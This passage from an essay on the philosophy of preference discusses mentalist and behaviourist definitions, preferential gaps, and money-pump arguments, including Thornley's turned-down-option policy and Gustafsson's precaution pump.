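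Hausman notes that on this reply, Tony and Vincent no longer count as making the same choice, and nobody could tell which choice each had made by watching them walk into the restaurant. Thoma accepts what she calls a "limited mentalism" about options, and so gives up Samuelson's hope of working from observable choices alone. But the only mental states she uses to describe the options are beliefs, so she does not have to say that Tony ranks or desires anything.

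Hausman thinks Thoma has conceded more than this. To learn what people believe, we have to assume something about what they want. If Amy says she believes it is raining, her words are evidence of her belief only if she is trying to tell the truth. Thoma can answer, as Hausman admits, that economists may leave this problem to others. Hausman also argues that if a preference is what someone would choose if they believed they faced two options, it is a disposition that depends on belief, and that such a disposition is already a mental preference. This seems to make mental preference too easy to have, since someone who orders soup purely out of habit has such a disposition but may never have compared soup with anything else.

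The belief argument therefore supports only a small change to the reliable-choice definition. On the revised definition, an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X when it believes that it is choosing between X and Y. This definition correctly implies that Tony prefers Vesuvio. The argument doesn't show that a preference has to involve an evaluation. An agent can always take B over A- without being mistaken about its options, so the argument gives us no reason to deny that it prefers B.

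### Preferences as real but unobservable

*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) separates two claims that are both called revealed preference. One is that choices are the only evidence economists should use, and the other is that economic theories are about nothing but choices. The paper illustrates the difference with archaeologists, who dig up pots and pans but have theories about how people lived. Someone who accepts a mental definition of preference has to reject the second claim but can accept the first.

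Their argument for mental preferences has three premises. First, the best theories of choice cannot be true unless something plays the role of preferences. Second, in a normal science, we should provisionally accept that whatever our best theories require is real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theories. For example, the standard theory of particle physics required the Higgs boson to exist before anyone had detected it. Third, economics is a normal science.

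The argument tells us less about what preferences are like. Standard theories of choice assume a complete ranking, so taken literally they imply that people's rankings have no gaps. Dietrich and List allow that a theory can simplify the mental states it describes, just as a physical theory simplifies a planet. That is reasonable, but it means economists' success with complete rankings is little evidence that people's actual rankings are complete.

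Their case is stronger where several explanations fit the same choices, a problem that philosophers of science call underdetermination. In an example of Amartya Sen's, a dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home takes the medium one when the host offers a large, a medium and a small apple. Without the large apple, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. Perhaps the guest is following a norm of politeness, wants the host's approval, or has preferences about apples in context, such as preferring not to take the largest one on offer. Dietrich and List argue that there is still a fact about which explanation is right. The explanations attribute different thoughts to the guest, who could tell us about them, and they can lead to different predictions in other situations. A guest who only wanted the host's approval might take the large apple once the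 host had left the room.

Much simpler choices raise the same problem once we allow gaps in a person's ranking. If someone's choices are perfectly consistent, exactly one complete ranking fits them, but Dietrich and List add in a footnote that several explanations may fit if we don't require the ranking to be complete. A person who always orders soup rather than salad might prefer soup, or might not rank the two at all and order soup out of habit.

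Economists can define preferences as mental states without looking for them in brain scans. Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economics should stay separate from the study of the brain, but think the argument for this supports a "brainless economics" rather than the mindless one that Gul and Pesendorfer defend. When a cat comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food, we can explain this by saying that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food there. If the cat then smells food in the living room, we can easily predict that it will go there next. Nobody could revise a neuron-by-neuron prediction in the same way. Evidence from the brain might still help us choose between rival accounts of what someone thinks or wants.

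A mental definition might also suit some purposes better than others. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that a mental interpretation is preferable for describing agents, but that we need a behavioural one to say how they should choose. If he is right, we may need one account of preference for the claim that rational agents ought to maximise expected utility and another for the claim that advanced agents will do so.

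### Functional roles and dispositions

Functionalists hold that a state is a preference because of the part it plays in producing behaviour. Beliefs represent the world to an agent, and preferences move the agent to act in light of those beliefs. A state in a computer could play the same part as a state in a brain. Dietrich and List accept a cautious version of this view, on which playing the part is a sign of a mental state, but having one may involve something more.

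Like behaviourists, functionalists ignore the details of the mechanism, but they require a state inside the agent that interacts with its beliefs. Schipper's imagined machine, which reads its answers off a list, seems to have no such state. A functionalist can therefore deny that it prefers anything, however closely its choices match a person's. Beck argues that functionalism also has the benefits Thoma claims for treating the mind as a black box, because an economist can ascribe a preference without knowing which process underlies it.

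Guala describes preferences as dispositions, like solubility. Salt and sugar are both soluble, though they dissolve by different processes, and we can say so without describing the chemistry. Similarly, preferences have different causes in different choosers, and sometimes in one chooser at different times. After a pepperoni pizza makes Tony ill, he refuses pepperoni once from a gut feeling, once because he remembers the illness and decides against pepperoni, and once out of habit. Guala counts all three refusals as expressions of one preference. He rejects behaviourism because preferences lead to choices only in combination with beliefs.

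Guala also rejects mentalism, because the preferences of some choosers have no interesting psychological explanation. His slogan is "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans". A buyer who compares cars two at a time and takes whichever is better in more respects can end up with preferences that form a cycle. This happens if X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price. Majority votes can lead a hiring committee into the same kind of cycle. Presenting the cars differently might help the buyer avoid the cycle, but the committee would have to change its voting rule. Guala also mentions hermit crabs, which are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one when experimenters give them electric shocks.

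Hausman accepts this point and grants that his definition covers only human preferences. A functionalist might instead say that committees and crabs have mental states too. Guala suspects this settles the matter by redefining "mental", since no single science explains the preferences of people, committees and crabs. Their disagreement seems to make little difference to gaps. Guala also lets a habit count as a preference, as the reliable-choice definition does, and this matters more. But he expects preferences to respond to costs. Tony would eat elsewhere if Vesuvio charged five dollars more for his favourite pizza. A cocaine habit that no price could alter would fall outside the theory of choice.

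### Thoma's doubts about folk psychology

Many philosophers see decision theory as a refined version of folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they want and believe. Thoma doubts this because the two describe options at different levels of detail. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices, a decision theorist has to use more detailed options than "coffee" and "tea", such as coffee on a morning with no meeting, when there is plenty of coffee left and she isn't running late.

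Thoma argues that people often have no attitudes to options described in such detail. Someone half asleep may make coffee with only the taste in mind. She would have made tea if there had been a meeting, so her choices are consistent, but she has never compared the two detailed outcomes. She may have done some unconscious weighing, but Thoma thinks it simpler to suppose that this weighing leads directly to a choice than that it produces a ranking, which then produces the choice.

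She also argues that such detailed preferences would explain little. If a child swaps one picture card for another and says "because I preferred it", we still want to know whether the new card was prettier or completed a set. A broader desire, such as wanting prettier cards or a complete set, is a more useful explanation, and we can infer it from a pattern of choices whether or not we think of preferences as mental.

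Hausman replies that we need only as much detail as the case requires. To predict what Thoma will drink, we should distinguish mornings with meetings from mornings without them, but we can ignore most other differences. He adds that a behavioural reading does no better, since an observer sees only that Thoma drinks coffee one day and tea the next, and a sore throat could make anyone's prediction wrong.

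This answer seems good for prediction, but the half-asleep coffee drinker is still a problem for anyone who thinks a preference is a judgement a person has made. On that definition, she has no preference between the two detailed outcomes, even though she would reliably choose one of them. Thoma counts this against mental definitions because they would then apply to fewer choices. One could also conclude that people's preferences have many gaps.

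### Choosing reliably without a preference

Suppose a donor chooses every year between a charity that teaches people to read and one that prevents early deaths. She has thought about it and doesn't judge either better than the other, but she always gives to the literacy charity out of habit. Like the habitual soup-eater, she has a preference on the reliable-choice definition, but if a preference is a ranking, she has a gap between the two charities.

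Hausman's assumptions about choice allow for this. They imply that someone who knows an option is available and prefers it to all the others will choose it, and that someone who chooses an option knowing what else is available prefers none of the alternatives to it. The donor's choice is consistent with both implications because she prefers neither charity. So on this account, reliable choice is necessary but not sufficient for preference in an agent with true beliefs.

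However, Hausman also says that whatever influences choices, apart from beliefs and constraints, does so by influencing preferences. The donor's habit influences her choice and seems to be neither a belief nor a constraint, so his account, taken strictly, implies that the habit has given her a preference for the literacy charity. She may well prefer a quick decision to a slow one, but that is not a ranking of the charities.

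Hausman describes the claim that preferences are total as a modelling choice, which suits many of economists' purposes but is poorly suited to understanding deliberation. Someone who wants a mental definition that allows for the donor's gap should therefore weaken this claim and accept that some causes of choice do not work through a ranking.

Functionalists could count the donor's habit as a preference or not, depending on what would change it. If modest news about what each charity achieves would change it, the habit works much as a preference does. If only a scandal would, it looks more like a way to avoid comparing the charities.

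### Could a person's evaluations be complete?

Completeness is much harder to satisfy for evaluations than for choices. Whether Jack prefers one scoop of ice cream or two depends on whether he has just had a large dinner, is on a diet, and might drip ice cream on his suit. Hausman concludes that preferences would have to rank complete states of the world to satisfy the economists' assumptions. Even ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible states and 523,776 pairs to compare. He calls a complete and transitive ranking of the options people face "a remarkable intellectual achievement", and takes this as a reason to think nobody has one.

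Jack could have a view about pairs he had never considered, however many there are. If he gave each feature a weight and added up the weights, ten numbers would be enough to rank all 1,024 states. But his weights may be unsettled. Suppose he gives the taste of a second scoop a weight of 3, and his diet a weight that is no more precise than 2 to 5. Then he has no view about whether to have the second scoop, and he can't form one by calculating further.

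Thoma draws a related distinction between being unable to compare two options and not having compared them yet. If preferences include the judgements a person would make on reflection, the person lacks a preference only when they are unable to compare the options. If preferences include only judgements the person has already made, they will lack a preference between almost any two options.

Hausman thinks completeness can still be a reasonable approximation when the options are few and familiar, as when someone chooses from a short list of cars. But he also writes that "Incomplete preferences are still preferences". In an earlier book, which Thoma quotes, he writes that an inability to compare options is "not itself a failure of rationality". He thinks, however, that people who cannot compare their options cannot choose between them on the basis of reasons. The donor is in this position,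 because she has a reason to choose quickly but no reason to choose that charity over the other.

### Evidence for gaps that choices do not show

A mental definition can distinguish two agents that a behaviourist has to treat alike. The first draws a new complete ranking at random before every choice, so it always has a view about whether B is better than A, even if that view changes from minute to minute. The second has a gap between A and B, which means it has no view on the question. To tell them apart, an observer would need other evidence, and Dietrich and List suggest verbal reports, psychological data, occasionally introspection, and choices in new situations.

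The simplest approach is to ask the agents. The agent with changing rankings would say that B is better at one moment and that A is better at the next, while the agent with a gap would make neither claim. The donor would presumably say that she always gives to the literacy charity, but not that it does more good.

Savage wanted decisions to settle such questions, and there is good reason to be careful with reports. Thoma cites evidence that people typically construct detailed preferences on the spot when researchers ask for them. Asking the donor which charity is better might therefore create a ranking she didn't have before, and the observer wouldn't notice that she had lacked one. Asking her why she chose as she did may be safer, though people can be wrong about that too. An observer could also check what she looks at before she decides. If she never reads about what either charity does,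 she is probably not comparing them.

The evidence for a gap in preferences depends on the chooser. A hiring committee cannot introspect, but its minutes might record that the members could not rank two candidates and appointed whoever had applied first. A hermit crab cannot report its evaluations, so biologists would need to understand how its nervous system produces its choices to show that it had a gap those choices did not reveal.

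## How can an agent with preferential gaps avoid a money pump by adopting a policy?

An agent with preferential gaps can end up worse off when it makes several choices in a row, whether the gaps are in its evaluations or only in its choices. A money pump is a series of choices that leaves an agent with something it strictly disprefers to an option it could have had. The earliest example, from 1955, involved a cycle of preferences. Levy (2014) retells it in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*. Mr S. prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. His department head lets him pay $25 to move from the assistant post to the associate one, and another $25 to move from there to the full professorship. A third payment would take him back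 to the assistant post, with less money than he had at the start.

Levy mentions two common replies. Frederic Schick suggested that Mr S. could notice where the offers were leading and refuse to go on. Edward McClennen suggested that he could resolve in advance to avoid trades that would end in his exploitation. Either way, Mr S. has to turn down a post he prefers to the one he holds, because for every post there is another he prefers. An agent with preferential gaps can protect itself without turning down an option it prefers to the one it holds.

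### The single-souring money pump

The philosopher Ruth Chang described an early version of the pump for gaps, which Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls the single-souring money pump. A souring of an option is a version that is worse in one respect and otherwise the same. Here, A- is a souring of A. The agent starts with A. It prefers A to A-, and it has a gap between B and each of them. It knows its decision tree, which maps all the choices it might face and where each one leads. The tree has two nodes, or points at which the agent may have to choose.

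- Node 1: the agent either keeps A, which ends the series, or swaps A for B.
- Node 2: if it swapped at node 1, it now either keeps B or swaps B for A-.

Suppose A is the Fabergé egg and B is the wedding album. A trader offers the album for the egg, then offers the egg back for the album and a dollar. An agent that accepts both offers ends up with the egg it started with and one dollar less.

Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, since it has no preference between the egg and the album, or between the album and the egg with a dollar less. An agent indifferent between the egg and the album would refuse the second swap.

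Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. This one is non-forcing, because rationality also permits the agent to keep A at node 1 or B at node 2. If it keeps B, the trader has only exchanged one item for another and may not have profited. But an agent that tossed a fair coin at each node would still make both swaps a quarter of the time and lose a dollar, so it needs a way to avoid making both.

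### The turned-down-option policy

Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that the agent strictly disprefers to one it previously turned down. At node 1 the agent hasn't turned anything down, so it may keep A or take B. If it takes B, it has turned down A, so the policy rules out A- and the agent keeps B. It therefore ends up with A or B, and never with A-.

The policy restricts the agent only when it has already turned down something better than the option on offer. If the agent starts with B and someone offers it A- without first offering A, the policy lets it accept, and sometimes it will. The agent also has to remember what it turned down, or at least which options that rules out. Someone who watched only its choice at node 2 could not explain why it always kept B there.

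### Why the policy never overrides a strict preference

Thornley argues that the agent never has to act against its own preferences to follow the policy, provided that it knows the decision tree and reasons backwards, working out what it would do at later nodes before it chooses at earlier ones. If it sometimes had to, the policy would be a poor defence against money pumps. The proof below assumes a finite tree in which nothing happens by chance.

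The policy never conflicts with the agent's strict preferences by ruling out a better option while allowing a worse one. Suppose the policy rules out Y, and the agent prefers Y to Z. The policy rules out Y only because the agent earlier turned down some option X that it prefers to Y. By transitivity, the agent also prefers X to Z, so the policy rules out Z as well.

This step fails without transitivity. Take an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it has turned down A and must now choose between B and C, the policy rules out B, because the agent prefers A to B, but allows C, because the agent doesn't prefer A to C. The agent must then take C even though it prefers B to C.

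The policy could also cause trouble by ruling out every available option. Suppose an agent gives up A and then has to choose between A- and A--, where A-- is slightly worse than A-. The policy rules out both. An agent that reasons backwards avoids this position because it sees that every option beyond the first node is worse than A, so it keeps A, as it would prefer to do anyway.

This works in general because the agent can start by picking a final option, M, such that it strictly prefers no other final option in the tree to M. At least one such option always exists, because the tree is finite and transitive strict preferences cannot form a cycle. The agent then makes whatever choices lead to M. No option it turns down along the way is strictly preferred to M, so the policy never rules M out. No option still available is strictly preferred to M either, so the agent never acts against a strict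 preference by continuing towards M.

At any node, the agent can also switch to a new target among the options that the policy still allows, provided that it doesn't strictly prefer any other allowed option to the new target. By the first step of the proof, it doesn't strictly prefer any ruled-out option to the new target either. It can then head for the new target just as it headed for M.

The proof needs transitivity only for strict preference, so it doesn't matter that this agent's lack of preference is not transitive.

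### When chance intervenes

A commenter on Thornley's post, MichaelStJules, objected that the policy goes wrong when the agent learns something between its choices. Suppose an agent turns down $40 in favour of a coin flip. Heads pays $100, and tails gives it a choice between $10 and $5. If the coin lands tails, the policy rules out both the $10 and the $5, because the agent prefers the $40 it turned down to either. Yet turning down the $40 wasn't foolish if the agent preferred the gamble, and it should now take the $10.

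Thornley amended the policy so that it applies only if no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime. Once the coin lands, the $40 no longer prevents the agent from taking the $10.

Read literally, though, the amendment allows the pump to work again. The trader could flip a coin between the two offers and make the second offer however it landed. That would resolve some uncertainty, so the policy would no longer stop the agent from taking A-. But before the trader's flip, the agent could see that swapping twice would lead to A- on either result, and that keeping A would be better. In the gambling case, it had no way to know before the flip that gambling would turn out worse than taking $40. So the agent needs to compare whole plans, including what each would give it on each result.

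### Missed gains and the Caprice Rule

Comparing plans also helps with a problem that the turned-down-option policy does not address. In the single-sweetening pump, the agent starts with A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A+, a slightly better version of A. An agent that keeps A at the first node ends up with A when it could have had A+. The turned-down-option policy allows this because the agent had not turned anything down when it decided to keep A.

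Nobody takes money from the agent in this case. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain. The agent that keeps A can be unexploitable, but it is not opportunistic.

Extra caution at each trade doesn't solve the problem. Thornley discusses the AI researcher John Wentworth's suggested policy of trading only for something strictly preferred to what one already has. An agent that follows it avoids the single-souring pump because it never swaps A for B. But for the same reason, it never gets A+ in the single-sweetening pump.

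Thornley later proposed the Caprice Rule, which he named after Brian Weatherson's similar rule for agents with several probability functions. The rule represents the agent's incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions. The agent must not make a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to an outcome that is better according to at least one function and at least as good according to all of them. It can choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

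| Sequence of choices | Souring pump | Sweetening pump |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | A, allowed | A, ruled out by A+ |
| Swap once and keep B | B, allowed | B, allowed |
| Swap twice | A-, ruled out by A | A+, allowed |

In the sweetening pump, the agent has to make the first swap, but it may then keep B or go on to A+, so its behavior still reflects its preferential gap between the two. As the proof requires, it also never has to choose an option when it could still get one it strictly prefers.

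An agent can follow this rule only if it knows something about future offers. Suppose it keeps A without knowing that the second offer would have been A+. Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. The agent missed a gain it had no reason to expect, so it is doubtful that it followed a dominated strategy in any sense that should worry it.

The agent might instead know that there is a 50% chance of a second offer, to trade B for A+. If it would accept that offer, swapping A for B is a lottery with an even chance of ending up with A+ or B. Suppose one of its utility functions assigns 2 to A, 2.5 to A+ and 0 to B, and another differs only in assigning 3 to B. The lottery has an expected utility of 1.25 on the first function and 2.75 on the second, while keeping A has a utility of 2 on both. The agent has no preference between swapping and keeping A, so it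 may do either. If it keeps A and the second offer would have come, it has been unlucky, but it didn't pass up a plan that it preferred at the time.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A naive chooser may fail to carry out its plan. It compares all the available plans and starts on one of the best, without considering whether it will stick to that plan. In the souring pump, it may make the first swap intending to get B. At node 2, it compares the plans still available and may take A-, because it has no preference between B and A-.

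A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and takes them into account at earlier nodes. At node 1, it knows it might take either option at node 2. It could decide not to swap, since swapping might leave it with A-, which is worse than A, and could not leave it with anything it prefers to A. This protects it from the loss, but it also has to pass up B, which it could have had for free.

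A resolute chooser adopts a plan and sticks to it, even where it would have chosen differently without the plan. It can swap A for B intending to keep B, and then keep it. The turned-down-option policy is a mild kind of resolute choice. The agent's earlier choices limit what it may choose later, but it doesn't have to commit to one plan.

### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson argues that a sophisticated chooser with preferential gaps is still vulnerable to money pumps. In his precaution money pump, the agent starts with A and receives up to four offers. The offers stop once it accepts one, and it keeps A if it refuses them all.

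| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | It gets A- | It receives the second offer |
| Second | It gets A-- | It receives the third offer |
| Third | It gets B | It receives the fourth offer |
| Fourth | It gets B-, a slightly worse version of B | It keeps A |

The agent prefers A to A-, A- to A--, and B to B-, and it has a preferential gap between each version of A and each version of B. The pump relies on a principle that Gustafsson calls Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose an agent can take X now, or go on to a choice between a worse version of X and some Y that it doesn't prefer to X. The principle requires it to take X, because if it went on it might end up with something worse than X and could not end up with anything it preferred.

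The sophisticated chooser starts from the last offer and works backwards. At the fourth offer, it has no preference between A and B-, so it might choose either. At the third, it can take B or risk ending up with B-, and it doesn't prefer A to B, so it takes B. At the second, it knows that refusing would lead to B, and it has no preference between B and A--, so it might take A-- or refuse. At the first, it can take A- or go on and risk ending up with A--, and going on can't lead to anything it prefers to A-, so it takes A-.

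If A is the egg, the agent pays a dollar to keep the egg to avoid paying two dollars for it later, even though it could have kept the egg for nothing. On Gustafsson's premises, rationality requires the agent to accept the first offer, so this pump is forcing.

Gustafsson derives the precaution principle from the single-souring pump. An agent that knowingly swaps A for B and then B for A- has made an irrational sequence of choices. He then uses a premise he calls Rational Decomposition, which is that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice if nothing is irrational about the agent's beliefs and preferences. His second premise, Decision-Tree Separability, is that the rationality of a choice depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. At node 2 the agent can reach only B and A-, and it has no preference between them, so taking A- is not irrational and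 the irrational choice must have been the first swap.

Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will actually do later, though it can depend on what the agent expects to do. The first swap is therefore irrational even for an agent that goes on to keep B. He derives the precaution principle from this, at least for cases like this one. He also assumes that if a gap remains when one option is made slightly worse, it also remains under some small worsening of the other. Without that assumption, the agent might prefer A to B-, and then it would refuse the fourth offer.

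An agent that follows the turned-down-option policy avoids this pump too. It can take B at the third offer. If it refuses B, the policy forbids it from taking B- at the fourth offer, so it keeps A. But if rationality requires the agent to follow the policy, Decision-Tree Separability is false, because whether the agent may take B- at the fourth offer would depend on an option it turned down at the third and can no longer reach.

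### Should the past matter?

Gustafsson defends separability by appealing to sunk costs. At node 2 of the souring pump, the agent can no longer get A, so it should make no difference that it once could have. If the agent takes A- and later regrets the outcome, it should regret the first swap, where it gave up A, which it prefers to A-, and not the choice at node 2, where it gave up only B.

Gustafsson has good objections to letting past decisions settle present choices when preferences are cyclic. A resolute Mr S. would have to turn down a post that he wanted more than the one he had. Acting against his preference at the time would be irrational. If he came to care about sticking to the plan for its own sake, we could ask why a bare past decision should matter to him now. Gustafsson also considers agents that lose the ability to depart from their plans, but he replies that this adds an option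 to the original decision tree.

Agents with gaps can use a weaker kind of resolve, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach. They follow a plan unless they prefer not to. He accepts that his objection to acting against one's preferences doesn't apply here, but says it is hard to see what would be irrational about departing from the plan. Suppose the agent has refused the first three offers, intending to keep A. It ruled out the plan leading to B- only because the plan leading to B was better, and that reason no longer applies because B is no longer available.

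This seems right, but it shows only that taking B- would not be irrational, not that keeping A would be irrational. The agent has no preference between A and B-, so it has to choose some other way, such as tossing a coin or taking whichever is nearer. If it lets its past choices break the tie, it gives up nothing that it now prefers, and it avoids ending up with B- when it could have had B. In the usual examples of the sunk cost fallacy, the person does give up something they prefer. Someone who sits through a dull film because they paid for the ticket would rather have spent the evening elsewhere.

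Gustafsson could accept that the agent may break ties in this way but deny that it must. He could then keep both separability and his argument that the first swap in the souring pump is irrational. But he applies that argument even to an agent that is certain it will keep B. It is hard to believe that the swap is irrational in that case, because the agent has no preference between A and B and knows it will get B.

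Someone who agrees could give up Rational Decomposition instead. Gustafsson discusses Wlodek Rabinowicz's example of an agent undecided between two complete rankings. One ranks B above A and A above A-, while the other ranks A above A- and A- above B. The first supports swapping A for B, and the second supports swapping B for A-, but both rank A above A-. Perhaps each swap is permissible and only the sequence is irrational. Gustafsson replies that a prohibition on the sequence would be useless if it never ruled out a choice at any particular moment, because it could not guide the agent away from completing the sequence. But an agent that has adopted the turned-down-option policy has that policy to guide it at node 2, even if rationality alone would have let it take A-.

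One could also hold that the first swap, A for B, is irrational only if the agent goes on to take A-. Gustafsson held this view in 2016 but now rejects it because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on the future.

These disputes matter most for the claim that rational agents ought to have complete preferences. They matter less for predicting what an agent will do, because an agent that reliably follows the policy won't end up with A-, whether or not rationality requires it to do so. It also has little reason to pay a dollar at the first offer in Gustafsson's pump, since the payment would protect it only from choices it won't make. An agent that often forgets what it has turned down has more reason to be cautious.

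Gustafsson also objects to agents that escape a money pump by revising their preferences. He argues that if an agent has to replace its preferences to avoid exploitation, then "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". This objection applies to the turned-down-option policy only if an agent forms a new preference by adopting the policy.

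## Is adopting such a policy the same as forming a preference?

In July 2024, a LessWrong user called Dweomite put this question to Thornley, who had written that an agent can follow the turned-down-option policy without ever changing its preferences or acting against them. Dweomite could not see how resolving always to choose B over A- differs from coming to prefer B to A-, which would close one of the agent's gaps. If they are the same, Gustafsson can say that the agent escaped the pump by doing what money-pump arguments recommend.

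Thornley apologised and narrowed his claim. He had meant that the policy never requires the agent to change or act against its strict preferences. That is true even if the agent forms a preference for B over A-, because it still prefers A to A- and has only added a strict preference where it had none. But adding a preference is one way of changing one's preferences. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli count it as a preference change when someone who has no full ranking of the films on a streaming service settles on one, although the viewer need not have given up any earlier preference.

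Thornley said that whether the agent has added a preference depends on what "preference" means. On the reliable-choice definition, resolving always to choose B over A- is the same as forming a preference. On a more demanding definition, such as the probability-shifting one, it isn't necessarily. He thought the more demanding definition might be more relevant here, since the question is whether agents will maximise expected utility. Dweomite replied that an agent unwilling to shift probability might be open to a money pump built from lotteries. Thornley also thought that, even on the reliable-choice definition, it matters whether money pumps force agents to complete their preferences at the start or only bit by bit.

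Both of them were discussing a resolution always to choose B over A-. The turned-down-option policy asks for less than that.

### Three resolutions

An agent with a gap between B and each version of A could protect itself from the souring pump in at least three ways.

- An unconditional resolution: always choose B over A-.
- A conditional resolution: choose B over A- after turning down A, and otherwise choose as before. For these three options, this is the turned-down-option policy.
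- A one-off plan: in this decision tree, swap A for B and then keep B.

The policy and a preference for B over A- each make the agent keep B at node 2. To tell them apart, an observer can repeatedly offer a choice between B and A- to an agent that has never had the chance to take A.

| Resolution | B or A-, after turning down A | B or A-, with no history | Preference for B on the reliable-choice definition? | Preference for B on a mental definition? |
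|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Always B | Always B | Yes | Not from the resolution alone |
| Conditional | Always B | Sometimes A- | No | No |
| One-off plan | Always B in this tree | Sometimes A- | No | No |

On the reliable-choice definition, the agent with the conditional resolution does not prefer B to A-, because its choice between them depends on whether it has already turned down A. Someone might object that it reliably chooses B after turning down A, and so prefers B at that point. But Bewley's investor, who kept whichever of the share and the cash she started with, raises the same problem. A behaviourist who varies the starting point in her case should also vary what came before the choice in this one.

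Two money pumps show that the conditional resolution differs from a preference. Let A+ and B+ be slightly improved versions of A and B, and suppose the agent has a preferential gap between every version of A and every version of B. In the first pump, the agent starts with A+, can swap it for B, and can then swap B for A. In the second, it starts with B+, can swap it for A, and can then swap A for B. If the agent makes the first swap each time, the turned-down-option policy has it choose B over A in the first pump and A over B in the second. No strict preference between A and B would produce both choices. Indifference wouldn't either, because an agent indifferent between A and B would prefer A+ to B and so would never make the first swap.

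The agent could not even resolve unconditionally to do both, since the two resolutions would contradict each other. So Dweomite described a stronger resolution than the one Thornley had proposed, and Thornley conceded more than he needed to. He could have said that the policy about turned-down options isn't a preference for B over A- on either definition, as long as B and A- are the things being ranked.

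The one-off plan is narrower still, because the agent reliably chooses B at node 2 only while today's plan is in force. If the same tree comes up tomorrow, the agent may plan to keep A. If the plan were included among the conditions held fixed when the observer repeats the choice, every decision would create a preference. Someone who tossed a coin between pizza and pasta, and is now boiling water for the pasta, would count as preferring pasta.

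Mental definitions treat the unconditional resolution differently from the other two. If an agent sometimes takes A- when it has no history, knowing that B is available, it does not rank B higher, at least assuming that agents who know their options choose what they most prefer. If an agent always takes B, neither its choices between B and A- nor its resolution shows whether it ranks B higher, because it may have adopted the rule to avoid comparing them, like the donor who gives to the literacy charity every year.

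### The black-box argument

Charlie Steiner and Lucius Bushnaq, who also commented on Thornley's post, thought distinctions between policies and preferences were irrelevant. They argued that decision theory concerns an agent's outward behaviour and treats whatever produces it as a black box, so an agent that behaves consistently has complete preferences, whatever is going on inside it.

Even if we accept that only behaviour matters, this argument's conclusion doesn't follow. The argument appeals to anyone who deals with an agent from the outside, because a trader who can't get a dollar out of the agent has little reason to care whether a policy or a preference stopped him. But the souring pump reveals only part of an agent's behaviour. In that pump, an agent with gaps and the turned-down-option policy ends up sometimes with A, sometimes with B, and never with A-. An agent that is indifferent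 between A and B may do the same, so an observer who watched only this pump could not tell them apart, however long he watched. If he then offered them B or A- with no history, the indifferent agent would always take B and the agent with gaps would sometimes take A-. The two agents therefore behave differently, and only the indifferent one has complete preferences over A, A- and B.

Anthony DiGiovanni, another commenter, made the related point that a single path of choices reveals little about an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent goes through the souring pump once, swapping A for B and then keeping B. Five complete rankings of the three options put A above A-. Two of them, with B first or level with A, would lead an agent with foresight to take this path. A gap would allow it too. If the agent had kept A instead, four of the five rankings would fit, and so would a gap. An observer who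 infers complete preferences because some ranking fits has therefore chosen one of several explanations. These explanations lead to different predictions, since an agent that ranks B first will swap every time, while one that ranks B level with A, or has a gap, may keep A next time.

The black-box argument would also wrongly count some cyclic preferences as transitive. A resolute Mr S., whose preferences over three academic posts are cyclic, could pay to move from the assistant post to the associate one, pay again to move to the full professorship, and then refuse to trade again. His three choices fit a transitive ranking, with the full professorship first and the assistant post last. If consistent behaviour in a series of trades were enough for well-ordered preferences, his preferences would no longer be cyclic, simply because he was resolute.

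Adopting the plan hasn't changed his preferences, as his behaviour elsewhere would show. With no plan in force, he takes the assistant post over the full professorship every time. On the reliable-choice definition, with posts as the options, his preferences are still cyclic. On a mental definition, he acts against his preference when he refuses the third move, because he still ranks the assistant post higher. He therefore needs resolve to refuse, which he wouldn't need if the plan had changed his preferences, because he would then want to stay where he was.

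### Preferences over histories

Thornley's own reply to the black-box argument was that we can't make predictions without first fixing what an agent's preferences are about. In his example, an agent pays to trade ice creams in a circle. It is wasting its money if it cares about flavours, but perhaps not if it cares about sequences of trades. Its behaviour is the same either way, so an observer has to decide what the agent's preferences are about before calling the behaviour consistent or inconsistent.

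A defender of the black-box argument might say that the objects of preference are whole histories, which include everything the agent did and everything that happened on the way to A, A- or B. Keeping B after turning down A is then a different outcome from getting B straight away. This makes the conditional resolution a preference on the reliable-choice definition, because the agent always picks "B, having turned down A" over "A-, having turned down A". So Dweomite's equivalence holds, but for histories rather than for A- and B themselves.

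The trouble is that almost any behaviour passes this test. Take any policy, and let h be a complete history of choices and chance events. Define

u(h) = 1 if every choice the agent makes in h follows the policy, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets an expected utility of 1, and no other behaviour can do better. In the souring pump, the utility function for the turned-down-option policy assigns 1 to keeping A, 1 to swapping once and keeping B, and 0 to swapping twice. The function for a policy of always swapping twice assigns 1 to swapping twice and 0 to the other two histories, so an agent that throws away its dollar every time maximises it. The recipe also works for the ice-cream trader. It leaves out only details such as how often an agent picks each of the histories its policy allows, since those all have the same utility.

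It is easy to describe an agent as maximising a function in this sense, but the description doesn't help predict what the agent will do. The observer needs to know the policy before he can write down the function, and the policy already gives him every prediction that the function does. If he knows only what the agent did in one decision tree, infinitely many functions will fit that behaviour but give different predictions for the next tree.

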